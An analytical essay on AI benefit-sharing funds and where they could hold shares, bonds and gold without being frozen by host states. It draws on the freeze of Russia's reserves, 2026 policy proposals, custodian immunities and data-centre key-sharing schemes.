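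His technical objection concerns the formula for how a central bank combines its assets. With the chosen setting, a bank that wanted to minimise its costs would hold a single asset instead of a mixture, so the equations used to solve the model would not describe its best choice. The 2025 version keeps the setting but partly answers the criticism by reporting that a basic simulation gave similar results with other settings, including one to which this objection does not apply.

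The comparison with Russia's $300 billion is also too pessimistic, because governments pay the higher yield only on debt they issue after yields rise. Ferrari Minesso and colleagues apply it to the whole stock of government debt and conclude that the extra interest would exceed the confiscated sum after about two years. If governments refinanced a sixth of their debt each year, the extra interest would be about $24 billion in the first year and $48 billion in the second. The total would pass $300 billion in the fifth year.

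The freeze already stops Russia from buying G7 bonds. The model compares confiscation with a world without sanctions, so it includes the loss of Russia as a buyer in the cost of confiscation. Much of any such loss would have occurred in 2022, and confiscating the principal now would not repeat it.

The model also omits the effect that opponents of confiscation fear most. It does not include damage to reputation, and other countries' bonds replace Western ones only if the modellers add them by hand. Ellison cites an estimate that the dollar's special status lowers American yields by about 250 basis points, and notes that China held $775 billion of US government bonds in 2024. Nobody has good evidence on whether confiscation would reduce this yield advantage, but losing even a tenth of it would have an effect as large as the whole 2025 estimate.

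### The Kyiv reply and Euroclear's warning

Hilgenstock and colleagues consider the fears exaggerated. They argue that central banks need assets that exist in large amounts, are easy to sell and have a market price, and that few such assets exist outside the G7 currencies. They calculate that if yields rose temporarily by 50 basis points in the confiscating countries, excluding the United States, debt costs would increase by $37.3 billion, including $10 billion for Japan, $6.3 billion for Britain and $4.9 billion for France. Yields might instead fall, because governments that used about €230 billion of Russian money would borrow less.

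Their institution is Ukrainian and favours confiscation, but their method is sounder on one point, because it applies the higher rate only to new, refinanced and variable-rate debt. The 50-basis-point rise is an assumption, not a forecast. A lasting rise would cost more each year as governments refinanced older bonds.

Their main inference is more doubtful. They reason that a central bank cannot use its reserves after either a freeze or a confiscation, so its reaction to a freeze should predict its reaction to a confiscation. This overlooks the value of getting the money back. At an interest rate of 3 percent, €100 returned without interest after ten years is worth about €74 today, whereas confiscated money is worth nothing to its former owner. The difference shrinks as a freeze gets longer, and €100 returned after 30 years is worth about €41 today.

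In November 2026, Euroclear's chief executive, Valérie Urbain, told the Belgian newspaper Le Soir that many investors had followed the previous year's debate and "now wonder whether Europe is still capable of upholding the rule of law", according to Sputnik's *Investors Doubt EU's Commitment to Rule of Law Over Frozen Russian Assets* (2026). She warned that transferring the frozen Russian assets to the EU or to a new body could cause money to leave Europe.

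Urbain hears from large investors directly, but her company, Euroclear, has a strong interest in the outcome. It earns fees on the assets clients leave with it and could face Russia's claims if someone else took the cash. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, also had a reason to publicise her remarks. In its account, she described withdrawals as possible and gave no figures for any that had occurred.

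The years since 2022 therefore provide good evidence that a freeze by a broad coalition, against a state that had invaded its neighbour, did not drive most reserves out of Western currencies. They do not show how central banks would react to confiscation, because no government has confiscated Russia's principal. Some central banks may have kept buying euros in 2026 because they considered confiscation harmless, and others because the EU had just decided against using the cash, but the IMF's figures do not record their reasons.

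## Proposals for AI benefit funds and the assets they would hold

An AI benefit fund would hold money, shares or other assets so that people outside the leading AI companies or countries receive part of AI's gains. Researchers have worked on versions of the idea since 2019, and American companies and politicians took it up in 2026. They have given much more thought to who should benefit than to where a fund would keep its assets. A central bank that distrusts the American government can exchange its dollars for euros or gold, but a fund that owned part of a leading AI company would have no such substitute, because few other assets would give it a similar claim on AI's profits.

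### A promise of future profit

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposed that AI companies promise to give away part of their profits before they had any serious prospect of earning them. The promise would apply only to profits too large to earn without a fundamental breakthrough in AI. The rate would rise with the company's profit as a share of gross world product, the combined output of all countries. In the paper's example, a company that makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion, owes $488 billion.

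| Profit as a share of world output | Rate | Profit in this bracket | Amount owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $268bn | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $2,412bn | $24bn |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $2,320bn | $464bn |
| Above 10% | 50% | $0 | $0 |

The company would keep about 90 percent of its profit. No company in 2019 was likely to earn that much, so the promise would have cost little to make, and O'Keefe and colleagues argued that American company law would let directors sign it for that reason. They accepted that a tax might be better overall, but a promise needed the consent of a few companies instead of a political majority, and the money could go to people in any country.

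Until a company earned such profits, the beneficiaries would have only a contract, and a custodian would have nothing to hold. The contract's value would depend on the courts that enforced it. O'Keefe and colleagues worried that companies would use loopholes and creative accounting, and conceded that the clause alone probably could not stop a company that deliberately broke its word. They left the question of who would distribute the money to later research and did not say where the distributor would keep it.

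### From donations to shares

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation, surveys ways countries could share AI's benefits. It distinguishes between sharing the resources needed to develop AI, sharing access to finished systems and sharing money. Money is the most flexible, because recipients can spend it on AI or anything else.

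Companies could pay the money themselves, as under the Windfall Clause. OpenAI had started with a similar rule that capped investors' returns and sent anything above the cap to a non-profit. By early 2025 it was planning to drop the cap to attract investors. Governments could instead tax AI profits and increase foreign aid, but Dennis and colleagues doubt that voters would support this. In 2023 only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded the UN's aid target of 0.7 percent of national income.

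The survey also describes a multilateral fund, financed by AI companies and the leading AI states, that would make grants to poorer countries. In another version, the fund would buy shares in companies along the AI supply chain, from chipmakers to model developers, and distribute the dividends internationally. If AI put many people out of work while enriching these companies, the fund would gain value when its beneficiaries most needed it. The survey's description does not specify where the fund would hold the shares.

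Dennis and colleagues argue that agreements between states often lack strong enforcement, so recipients would have reason to doubt the promises of a leading AI state. They also warn that such a state could let other countries come to depend on its AI systems and then threaten to cut off access unless those countries adopted certain policies. Their warning concerns access to AI. Extending it to a fund's shares or cash is a reasonable inference, since a state can block a payment at least as easily as a service.

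### Selling shares to the whole world

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) proposes wide share ownership instead of donations. One or more companies would develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), and people and governments everywhere could buy their shares. Rival governments could buy too, perhaps up to 20 percent for any one country. Investors would pay for the shares and receive the profits.

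Shares would not have to carry votes in proportion to their claim on profits. In one illustration, anyone in the world may buy shares with one vote each, but only citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI may buy shares with ten or a thousand votes each. An investor from another country could therefore own a large part of the profits but have little say over the company.

People in poor countries could afford few shares. Bostrom suggests that governments, charities or even a UN body could hold shares for them, which would amount to an AI benefit fund. He asks critics to compare his model with the likely alternatives. If the United States nationalised AGI development, 95.8 percent of the world's population would own none of it. He estimates a Gini coefficient of 0.96 for that arrangement and 0.90 to 0.92 for the world's shares, where 0 means that everyone owns the same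 amount and 1 means that one person owns everything. His model's advantage is small, and it assumes that people would own AI companies as widely as they own other companies. Founders and early investors often keep large stakes, so the real distribution could be more unequal.

### How much control owners would have

In June 2026 two researchers at Epoch AI, an American research group, ranked ways of sharing AI's output by how much control they give people over the capital that produces it. The scale that Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, propose runs from least to most control:

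1. Philanthropy: the owners of the machines choose to give some of the income away.
2. Universal basic income: the state pays everyone cash.
3. A sovereign wealth fund: the state owns shares, votes them and distributes the dividends.
4. Universal basic capital: the state gives citizens shares or other capital of their own.
5. Universal basic capital with "kill switches": citizens can also shut down some of the equipment.

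Trammell and Ho ask whether people could rely on the state to keep paying them once machines did most of the work and a strike no longer hurt anyone. They are not sure that people need more control, because rich countries already support many elderly and disabled people whose labour has little market value. They set aside how the state would raise the money.

Trammell and Ho write that citizens with their own shares would receive dividends "wherever the company relocates". A foreign owner would receive them only if the governments with jurisdiction over the payment allowed it. Russia's central bank, for example, cannot spend the interest on its bonds at Euroclear. A foreign fund with shares in an American company would have a shareholder's rights on paper, but if the United States could stop its dividends at will, its income would depend on American goodwill, much as in the philanthropic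 case. Trammell and Ho do not discuss foreign custody or sanctions, so this comparison is also an inference.

### The national proposals of 2026

OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" on 6 April 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026). The fund would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth, including people with no investments. DevStyler reported that policymakers and AI companies would decide together how to provide the initial money, and that the fund would buy long-term assets, some of them tied to AI companies. OpenAI called its ideas "early and exploratory" in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026).

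President Trump said on 5 June that he was interested in giving the American public a stake in the leading AI companies. 鲍 writes in *美国版“AI全民红利”？* that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, objected that government ownership would bring the state and the companies too close together and could lead to mass surveillance. In South Korea, the president's policy chief, Kim Yong-beom, had already suggested a "citizen dividend" from AI's excess profits.

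In July the Financial Times reported a more specific idea from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Each leading American AI company would give 5 percent of its shares to a government fund (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*). OpenAI's 5 percent would have been worth about $42.6 billion, according to Universal Asset Owners' *The State Buys In*, which found no sign that the other companies had agreed.

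Senator Bernie Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, introduced in June 2026, would impose a one-time tax on every AI company with at least $200 million a year in AI sales, taking 50 percent of its shares. The shares would go into a trust fund in the US Treasury, and seven commissioners, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would vote them. The fund would be worth about $7 trillion at the valuations of the time, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. It would distribute 5 percent of its value each year, or $350 billion, enough for slightly more than $1,000 per American.

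All these funds would serve the citizens of one country. Sanders's bill would also take shares from foreign owners. If a charity in Kenya owned 2 percent of an American AI company, the tax would leave it with 1 percent, and the dividends on the other 1 percent would go to Americans. In early October 2026, *Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron, 2026) still described American AI wealth funds as an idea in circulation.

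| Proposal | Who pays | Who benefits | What the beneficiaries or their fund would hold | Where the assets would be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause, 2019 | AI companies that sign | People everywhere | A promise, later cash | Not specified |
| Multilateral fund, 2025 | AI companies and leading AI states | People in other, mainly poorer countries | Cash or shares | Not specified |
| Open global investment, 2025 | Investors | Shareholders in any country | Shares | Company in a host state such as the US; custody of the shares not specified |
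| Universal basic capital, 2026 | The state | Its citizens | Shares or equipment | Not specified |
| Altman's 5 percent, 2026 | AI companies | Americans | Shares | A US government fund |
| Sanders's bill, 2026 | AI companies' shareholders | Americans | Shares | US Treasury |

### Why a share depends on the host state

If a fund holds cash or bonds, its choice of custodian and currency largely determines which governments can interfere, as with Russia's reserves. If it holds shares in an AI company, it also depends on the host state, where the company is incorporated and whose law governs it. A bond issuer defaults if it does not pay the fixed sum it owes, but shareholders are entitled only to part of whatever profit the company makes and its directors distribute. The host state can reduce that profit without giving any custodian an order.

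Suppose a fund in Geneva owns 1 percent of an American company that earns $50 billion a year and pays it all out as dividends, so the fund receives $500 million. If the United States then forbids the company to sell its best models abroad, and profit falls to $30 billion, the fund receives $300 million. If a special tax also takes half of that profit, the fund receives $150 million. In both cases, the fund still owns 1 percent of the company, and the Swiss custodian's records have not changed.

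The host state can also act on the shares themselves. Its company law determines how many new shares a company may issue and what rights they carry. The American Action Forum, a think tank critical of Sanders's bill, points out that the bill would override the company rules and shareholder votes that normally govern new shares. Bostrom notes that the US committee that reviews foreign investment can cap foreign ownership or restrict foreign shareholders' votes. Sanders's bill would still apply to a company that moved abroad to avoid it if the company's managers stayed in the United States or most of its shareholders remained the same.

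Computing hardware is different because the state where it is located has physical control of it. A fund that owned a data centre in Kenya could keep running it even if the United States objected, at least for a while. But unlike gold in a vault, a data centre needs replacement chips and models to run on them. Chips age quickly, and the United States restricts exports of the most advanced ones, so the fund might need American permission to replace them.

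### The withdrawal of two models in June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so within hours it withdrew both models for everyone, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein 2026).

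The department had probably used a type of letter that imposes an export licence requirement immediately, without public consultation. The United States had never before enforced export controls on access to an AI model. Rozenshtein, an American law professor, thought the legal basis was plausible but doubted that it covered remote use. Tech Policy Press explains that a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, normally stay on American servers while customers abroad send requests and receive answers. Sacks said a tester had bypassed Fable's safeguards in a way that could help make a cyberweapon work, but Anthropic said the tester had found only minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about.

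Lawfare reported in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) that the models returned on 1 July.

The government took no shares and blocked no dividends, and the interruption lasted less than three weeks. But within hours the order had stopped a company from selling its best products, and a foreign shareholder could not have avoided this by holding its shares in Zurich or Singapore. A technology industry source quoted in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) warned that foreign customers would hesitate to buy American AI if they thought Washington could switch it off. Euroclear has given a similar warning about investors who fear confiscation.

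### Whether wide ownership protects foreign investors

Bostrom expects governments to be tempted to expropriate a successful AGI company, because it would earn enormous profits, employ few people for its size and perhaps take the blame for mass unemployment. He therefore wants as many influential people as possible to own its shares. Politicians and business leaders in the host state would then have a reason to oppose an expropriation, since they would lose money from it. Foreign owners would object as well, and their governments could put pressure on the host. He compares this to multinational companies that invite prominent local families to invest with them in countries with unreliable courts.

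He would add pledges, laws and treaties in which the host state promised not to nationalise the company, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell. He also suggests spreading some of its assets across countries and giving several governments shared keys to its data centres.

Local families protect a foreign investor when the government cannot hurt the foreigner without hurting them. This holds if the government nationalises the whole company, but not if it takes only one country's shares. Suppose Americans own 70 percent of an AI company, a rival state owns 10 percent and everyone else owns 20 percent. If the United States cancels the rival's shares, the Americans' stake rises to almost 78 percent, so they gain financially from the expropriation. The freeze of Russia's reserves also singled out one owner.

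Bostrom mentions sanctions once, noting that investors from sanctioned countries might need special waivers to buy shares. He does not consider what would happen if the host state imposed sanctions after they had bought them, and he does not mention custodians or Russia's reserves.

Wide ownership may also protect foreigners less as AI succeeds. AI companies currently need a lot of capital, and a government that frightened foreign investors would make that capital more expensive. Once a company can pay for its growth from its own profits, the host state loses less by driving those investors away and gains more by taking their shares. Economists call this the obsolescing bargain. A government offers a foreign mining company good terms until the mine is built, and worse terms afterwards. A host state with large tax revenues from AI would also need to sell fewer bonds to foreigners, so it might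 worry less about its reputation for protecting their property. If other countries depended on its AI, they would find it hard to retaliate.

Bostrom could answer that domestic owners would still resist because they would fear losing their own shares next. This reply is good when the government claims a general power to take shares from anyone, but weaker when it singles out a hostile state that most citizens regard as a special case.

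Domestic owners may also be too few to block such a fund in a democracy. By Bostrom's figures, the richest 1 percent of Americans own 54 percent of the country's publicly traded shares. Most voters would gain more from Sanders's $1,000 a year than they would lose on their investments. Stanciuc (2026), in *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*, reports a survey in which 69 percent supported making AI companies hand over half their stock to a public fund. One survey is weak evidence of how people would vote after a long campaign against the idea, but it suggests that opposition from wealthy shareholders would not be enough to defeat it.

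A public fund that owned shares in AI companies on behalf of every American would give voters a reason to protect those companies. It would not give them the same reason to protect foreign shareholders, because cancelling foreigners' shares would increase the fund's dividends.

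## Where an AI benefit fund could be held and who would control it

The host state's voters may gain from cancelling foreigners' shares, so foreign shareholders need some other protection. Keeping the shares with a custodian in another country would protect only a minority of what an AI benefit fund is likely to own.

### An example fund of $100 billion

Suppose a private foundation holds $100 billion in shares, bonds and deposits for people in 50 countries. The shares pay dividends of 2 percent a year, and the bonds and deposits pay 3 percent interest.

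| Asset | Value | Income per year | Who can interfere wherever the custodian is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares in American AI companies | $40bn | $0.8bn | United States |
| US government bonds | $15bn | $0.45bn | United States |
| Dollar deposits | $10bn | $0.3bn | United States |
| Euro-area government bonds | $15bn | $0.45bn | EU and the issuing states |
| Gold | $20bn | none | Nobody |

Even if the foundation kept everything in Zurich, the United States could interfere with $65 billion of the assets and $1.55 billion of the $2 billion in yearly income. The final record of who owns an American company's shares is in the United States, either at a depository in New York or in the company's own register. The US Treasury pays the interest on its bonds, and large dollar payments go through American banks.

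The Zurich custodian would probably hold the shares in an omnibus account, so an American block on that account would also hurt the custodian's other clients. The United States could avoid this by threatening to sanction the custodian unless it blocked the foundation's shares. Few international banks could survive without access to dollars, so the custodian would probably comply.

Moving the fund abroad therefore gives another government the power to block it, and the United States keeps that power. The choice of custodian matters most for the $20 billion in gold and the $15 billion in euro bonds. The foundation could reduce its exposure to the United States by buying shares in Chinese AI companies or Asian chipmakers, but it would then depend on more host states.

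The fund's immunity also depends on its legal form. A private foundation has no sovereign immunity. If the 50 governments owned the fund together, they could claim immunity against most creditors, though not the stronger kind that protects central banks. A treaty could create a new international organisation with its own immunity.

| Custodian | Who could block transfers | Who could stop the income | Who could settle a dispute over the trustees | What beneficiaries could do in reply |
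|---|---|---|---|---|
| American bank | United States | United States; EU for euro bonds | American courts | Sue in the United States |
| Euroclear | EU and Belgium; United States for $65bn | The same | Belgian courts | Challenge the freeze in the EU's courts |
| Bank in Switzerland, Singapore or the Gulf | Local government; United States for $65bn | The same; EU for euro bonds | Local courts | Take other business elsewhere |
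| BIS or World Bank | The institution itself; United States for $65bn | The same; EU for euro bonds | The institution, under pressure from its members | Lobby the member governments |
| Beneficiary states | Each government for its own part; United States for $65bn | The same; EU for euro bonds | Each government | Keep the gold they hold |

### New York and Brussels

An American custodian would expose the fund to the fewest governments, but the most important one, the United States, could act very quickly because the president can declare an emergency and block foreign property without asking Congress. If a foreign state owned the account, the State Department could also certify who may sign for it, as it did with Afghanistan's reserves.

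A private foundation would avoid certification, which applies to the accounts of foreign states and their central banks. It would also have a better claim to compensation if the United States confiscated its assets, since the Supreme Court's 1931 ruling protected a foreign company and may not protect a foreign state. Neither advantage helps much against a freeze, which can last many years.

Starting a freeze is harder in the EU, where sanctions normally need unanimity. If some beneficiaries lived in EU countries, their governments would have a reason to block one. But the EU bypassed the unanimity requirement for Russia's reserves in December 2025, and if it froze a fund the same way, getting the fund released could be very hard.

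A freeze at Euroclear would also take much of the fund's income, even if the $30 billion in bonds held there were never confiscated. Once the bonds matured, Euroclear would keep what it earned on the cash. At 3 percent, the foundation would lose $900 million a year, or 45 percent of its income.

### Switzerland, Singapore and the Gulf

The obvious alternative to a large power is a small financial centre with a reputation for neutrality. Switzerland has the strongest such reputation, but it decided to adopt the EU's sanctions on 28 February 2022, four days after the invasion, according to the Swiss government's economic affairs office (SECO, *Switzerland adopts EU sanctions against Russia*).

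Switzerland has banned all transactions related to managing the Russian central bank's reserves since 25 March 2022, according to SECO's *CHF 7.4 billion of Russian central bank assets held in Switzerland* (2023). The government did not learn how much it had immobilised until 2023, after it ordered everyone holding such assets to report them. The total was 7.4 billion francs, about 4 percent of what Euroclear held for the bank.

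The Swiss ban came 25 days after the EU's. A delay like that could give a fund's owner time to withdraw its assets, if it had somewhere else to put them. But Switzerland could act faster next time, so such a delay is not much to rely on.

The Swiss government has not taken income from the frozen assets, but this is weak evidence of restraint. Swissinfo's *Frozen Russian assets are not very profitable, say Swiss authorities* reports that the assets in Switzerland, unlike those in Belgium, produce no substantial profits. When the EU abandoned its reparations loan in December 2025, SECO said that any international agreement on using the money must respect international law and preserve financial stability, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland keeps tabs on EU’s Russian funds debate*.

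In September 2026 Swiss voters rejected a constitutional amendment that would have limited their government's power to impose sanctions. More than 70 percent of voters and every canton voted against it, Xinhua's *Swiss voters reject initiative to tighten constitutional neutrality* (2026) reported. According to the Swiss Federal Council's *Neutrality Initiative*, the amendment would have forbidden sanctions against states at war, except UN sanctions and measures to stop others from evading sanctions. Ruberry's *Swiss vote down neutrality measures* (2026) notes that it would have prevented Switzerland from sanctioning Russia. Foreign minister Ignazio Cassis said Switzerland would continue to decide on sanctions case by case.

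The amendment would have given foreign owners a promise that the Swiss government could not withdraw over a weekend, but it would have protected an AI benefit fund only in some disputes. If the United States and China were in a dispute over AI exports but not at war, Switzerland could still have joined either side's sanctions.

Singapore also imposed sanctions on Russia in March 2022 without waiting for the UN. The Gulf monarchies did not join the sanctions, so a custodian in Dubai or Riyadh would be less likely to follow a Western coalition. Their governments still have reasons to listen to Washington, because most of their currencies are pegged to the dollar and they want American chips for their data centres. If a Gulf government did block the fund, the trustees would depend more on persuading the ruler than on winning in court.

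Small financial centres get a large part of their business from foreign clients, so they would lose more than the United States if those clients left. This gives them a reason not to start a freeze, which is an advantage for the fund, but they are too small to hold out for long against a large power that wants them to join one.

### What a founding treaty protects

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which holds the Afghan Fund's money, has some of the strongest legal protection of any custodian. Article 10 of its *Constituent Charter* (1930) makes the bank's own property and "all deposits and other funds entrusted to it" immune from seizure, confiscation and similar measures, in peace and in war. Switzerland promised Germany, Belgium, France, Britain, Italy and Japan that it would not change the charter without their agreement. If the BIS and the Swiss government disagree about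 the charter, an international tribunal decides.

The charter protects deposits from governments, but it does not oblige the BIS to serve every depositor. On 10 March 2022 the BIS suspended the Russian central bank from all its services and meetings, according to Reuters' *BIS suspends Russia central bank from all services* (2022). The National Bank of Ukraine says it had requested the suspension, in *Bank for International Settlements Suspends russian central bank’s Access to BIS Services*.

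A BIS spokeswoman said the bank was following sanctions "as applicable" and would not be "an avenue for sanctions to be circumvented" (Al Arabiya, *Bank for International Settlements suspends Bank of Russia*, 2022). By SECO's dates, the BIS suspended the Bank of Russia 15 days before Switzerland, its host country, banned transactions with the Russian central bank, so the Swiss ban cannot have compelled the suspension. The BIS's owners include the central banks of most countries that had already frozen Russia's reserves, and it needs access to those countries' markets.

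The immunity is also weaker outside Switzerland, and the BIS invests much of its money abroad. In Britain, the BIS's *Host Country Agreement* forbids the government to seize or "freeze" BIS property. But another article allows the BIS to do business with other institutions only if it complies with British sanctions, and a third preserves Britain's right to protect its national security. If the foundation kept its gold in London through the BIS, Britain could sanction the foundation without freezing the BIS's account. The BIS could then no longer carry out the foundation's orders, and the gold would stay in London.

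Canada's *Bank for International Settlements (Immunity) Act* (2007) exempts the BIS and any property entrusted to it from government measures. But the cabinet can withdraw the exemption for reasons of national security or foreign policy, which are the usual reasons for a freeze.

The World Bank's immunity has a similar gap. Its founding articles, in the 1944 text reproduced by the National Library of New Zealand, make its assets immune from confiscation and "any other form of seizure" wherever they are. They also bar member states, and anyone whose claim derives from a member state, from suing the bank. Nearly every country is a member, so if the bank ran the fund and stopped paying one country, that country's government could not take it to court.

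The World Bank stopped all its programmes in Russia and Belarus on 2 March 2022, according to a World Bank (2022) statement. The decision had little effect on Russia, because the bank had approved no new loans there since 2014.

Even the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, a Beijing-based development bank under Chinese leadership, put its Russian and Belarusian business "on hold", although Russia was a founding member with 6.7 percent of the shares (Bermingham, *China-backed AIIB puts Russia and Belarus lending ‘on hold’*). China held 30 percent of the shares. The bank raises much of its money from international investors, which may have mattered more than its shareholders' politics.

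Both development banks stopped lending their own money, so their conduct is weaker evidence than the BIS's of how a custodian would treat money it holds for others. Still, all three institutions acted against a member within weeks, and no government had to override their immunity. An international body would protect the fund well against creditors and against seizure by a single government. It would protect a particular country's share of the payments much less, because the body's members could vote to stop paying that country.

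The founders could limit that discretion by writing the conditions for payment into the treaty, as the parties to the Algiers escrow did for Iran's money. They would also need a second custodian for the shares, since the BIS mainly takes deposits and gold.

### Custody by the beneficiaries

If no foreign custodian is safe, the 50 countries could each take $2 billion and hold it themselves. This would work for the gold, because each country would keep its $400 million share at home, where a foreign government could seize it only by invading.

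Holding the American shares in each country's own depository could make it easier for the United States to freeze one country's shares. A depository in Nairobi would still hold them through New York, and the United States would know which account was Kenya's. It could block that account without affecting the other 49. If one foundation held all the shares in a single account, the United States would have to stop everyone's dividends, including those of people in friendly countries, or persuade the trustees to exclude Kenya.

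Pooling protects a country the host state dislikes, as long as the other beneficiaries are countries the host does not want to hurt and the trustees refuse to exclude anyone. It also creates one account that the host can block with a single order. Bostrom hopes that wide ownership will deter expropriation, which is more likely with a pool than with shares that each country holds in its own name.

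Home custody also gives each government control over its citizens' money. A government could spend the income on its army or its supporters, and the intended recipients would have to rely on their own courts to challenge this. If two rivals claimed to govern a country, as in Venezuela, the foundation would have to decide which one to pay. The foundation could avoid some of these problems by paying people directly, but the banks and mobile payment companies delivering the money would still have to obey their own governments.

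### Splitting the fund among five custodians

An investor who cannot find one safe custodian usually divides the money among several. Suppose the foundation gives $20 billion to each of five custodians, and each has a 10 percent chance of blocking access to its share.

Splitting the fund equally among five custodians does not change the expected loss of $10 billion. With a single custodian, the foundation has a 10 percent chance of losing access to all $100 billion, while with five it has a 10 percent chance of losing access to each $20 billion share.

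Dividing the fund among five custodians greatly reduces the risk of losing everything only if they decide independently. If each has a 10 percent chance of blocking the fund, the chance that all five do so is 0.001 percent if they decide independently, but still 10 percent if they always act together. The G7 countries and the EU froze Russia's reserves together in 2022, so the foundation would gain almost nothing by dividing its assets among New York, London, Brussels, Tokyo and Toronto.

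Splitting also makes small losses more common. The chance that at least one of five independent custodians blocks its part is 41 percent.

The foundation could add a voting rule under which a payment goes ahead if enough custodians approve it. Assuming the custodians decide independently, a rule requiring four of the five to approve would let two refusals stop a payment, which would happen 8.1 percent of the time. If only three had to approve, stopping a payment would take three refusals, which would happen 0.9 percent of the time.

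Such a rule cannot release assets that a government has frozen, but it works for regular payments because each custodian holds enough to make them on its own. The foundation pays out $2 billion a year, so any one of the approving custodians could cover ten years of payments from its $20 billion, if it could sell the assets.

A lower threshold also makes theft easier. Suppose each custodian also has an independent 10 percent chance of approving a payment it should refuse, perhaps because its government is pressuring it. An improper payment would succeed 0.05 percent of the time if four approvals were required, 0.9 percent if three were, and 41 percent if only one was. Three of five is a reasonable compromise between the two dangers.

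To find custodians that decide independently, the foundation might have to accept riskier ones. It could choose, for example, the United States, Switzerland, China, India and the United Arab Emirates. Some of these have weaker courts or fewer limits on the government, so the last column below doubles the risk for each custodian.

| | Allied custodians that always act together, 10% risk each | Independent custodians, 10% risk each | Independent custodians, 20% risk each |
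|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $10bn | $10bn | $20bn |
| Chance that at least one blocks its part | 10% | 41% | 67% |
| Chance of losing everything | 10% | 0.001% | 0.03% |
| Payment blocked if four must agree | 10% | 8.1% | 26% |
| Payment blocked if three are enough | 10% | 0.9% | 5.8% |

The foundation would expect to lose twice as much with the riskier group, but under the rule of three it could make its payments more reliably than with five safe allies. For people who live on those payments, that reliability could be worth the extra $10 billion of expected loss. A university endowment that could wait out a freeze might prefer the allies.

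Real custodians' decisions are partly correlated. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that all five join a common freeze, and that otherwise each has about a 5.3 percent chance of freezing independently. Each custodian's overall risk is still 10 percent, but under the rule of three the chance of a blocked payment rises from 0.9 percent to 5.1 percent, nearly all of it from the common freeze. No voting rule can reduce the risk below 5 percent, because a common freeze includes all five custodians.

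The table also assumes that each custodian controls what it holds. That is roughly true of the gold, but the United States could interfere with the $65 billion in American shares, dollar deposits and US bonds even if five custodians on five continents held them. If the risk of American action is 10 percent, the foundation has at least a 10 percent chance of losing access to $65 billion under every arrangement in the table.

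### Spreading data centres and sharing the keys

To counter the host state's power, Bostrom suggests that an AI company spread its assets, and not just its shareholders, across several countries. It could keep some of its data centres and copies of its model weights abroad, and put part of its intellectual property in foreign holding companies. If the United States seized the company, it would not get everything, which might make seizure less attractive. Foreign governments could also seize the data centres on their territory as a last resort if the United States broke its promises.

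Bostrom also proposes a technical measure for the data centres that remain in the United States. Several countries would each receive a cryptographic key, which lets its holder sign messages that nobody else can forge. The countries would regularly send signed messages to the data centres, which would keep running only while enough messages arrived.

Suppose nine countries hold keys and the data centres need messages from at least four of them to keep running. Six countries would have to stop sending messages to shut them down, which matches Bostrom's example of a two-thirds majority. If the data centres needed seven messages, any three countries could shut them down. If they needed all nine, every country would have a veto.

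This would give foreign shareholders a way to respond that a Swiss custodian cannot offer. If the United States cancelled their shares, their governments could halt the machines that make the shares valuable, and the American owners would lose their profits too. Trammell and Ho discuss such switches for individual citizens and liken their use to a strike by the owners of capital. They also warn that badly built destruction mechanisms in critical infrastructure would pose "immense risks".

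If hospitals and power companies in the nine countries depended on the data centres, their governments would hurt their own people by carrying out the threat to halt them. The governments might do so after an outright expropriation, but probably not over a delayed dividend. The host could exploit this by reducing foreigners' rights in small steps, none of them serious enough to provoke a shutdown.

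The keys also give countries vetoes that they could use for reasons unrelated to shareholders' rights. Bostrom wants countries to use them only until the host respects their contracts, but the data centres cannot check why a message is missing. Six governments could therefore demand cheaper access to the models, or stop a company that competed with their own. Some people would welcome a similar power to pause dangerous AI development, but it would serve a different purpose and need different rules.

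Spreading the data centres across countries has a similar effect, because each host state becomes something like a custodial jurisdiction for the machines on its territory. It could seize them if the United States broke a promise, or simply because it wanted them.

Physical control may also defeat the keys eventually, because the United States could send engineers into the American data centres to replace the equipment that checks the messages. How long that took would depend on how deeply the designers had built the checks into the chips. The keys might therefore give foreign owners only weeks or months to negotiate.

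### A plan with nine founding states

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes a more detailed arrangement, in which the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea would found a joint AGI project. The United States would have 52 percent of the votes and half of the data centres. The leaders of all nine states would have access to kill switches. If any of them could use a switch alone, the project would have nine separate vetoes. Bostrom's minimum number of messages is meant to avoid this.

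The founders would also encrypt the model weights and split the decryption key among themselves, so that at least six of the nine would have to agree to unlock them. Cryptographers already know how to split a key so that any six parts restore it and five reveal nothing. Forethought's weights would therefore stay locked by default, and any four founders could keep them locked, whereas Bostrom's data centres would run unless six countries objected.

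Forethought proposes this part of the plan only if it is technically feasible. One difficulty is that computers normally need decrypted weights to run a model, so once six founders had unlocked the weights for use in an American data centre, the United States might be able to copy them.

Part of this plan resembles an AI benefit fund. It reserves 10 percent of the project's equity for all countries "in good standing", meaning those that have not trained large models without permission or attacked a member. Half of that equity is split equally among the countries and half by population. If the project distributed $1 trillion in a year, and 190 countries qualified, each would receive about $263 million plus roughly $6 per inhabitant.

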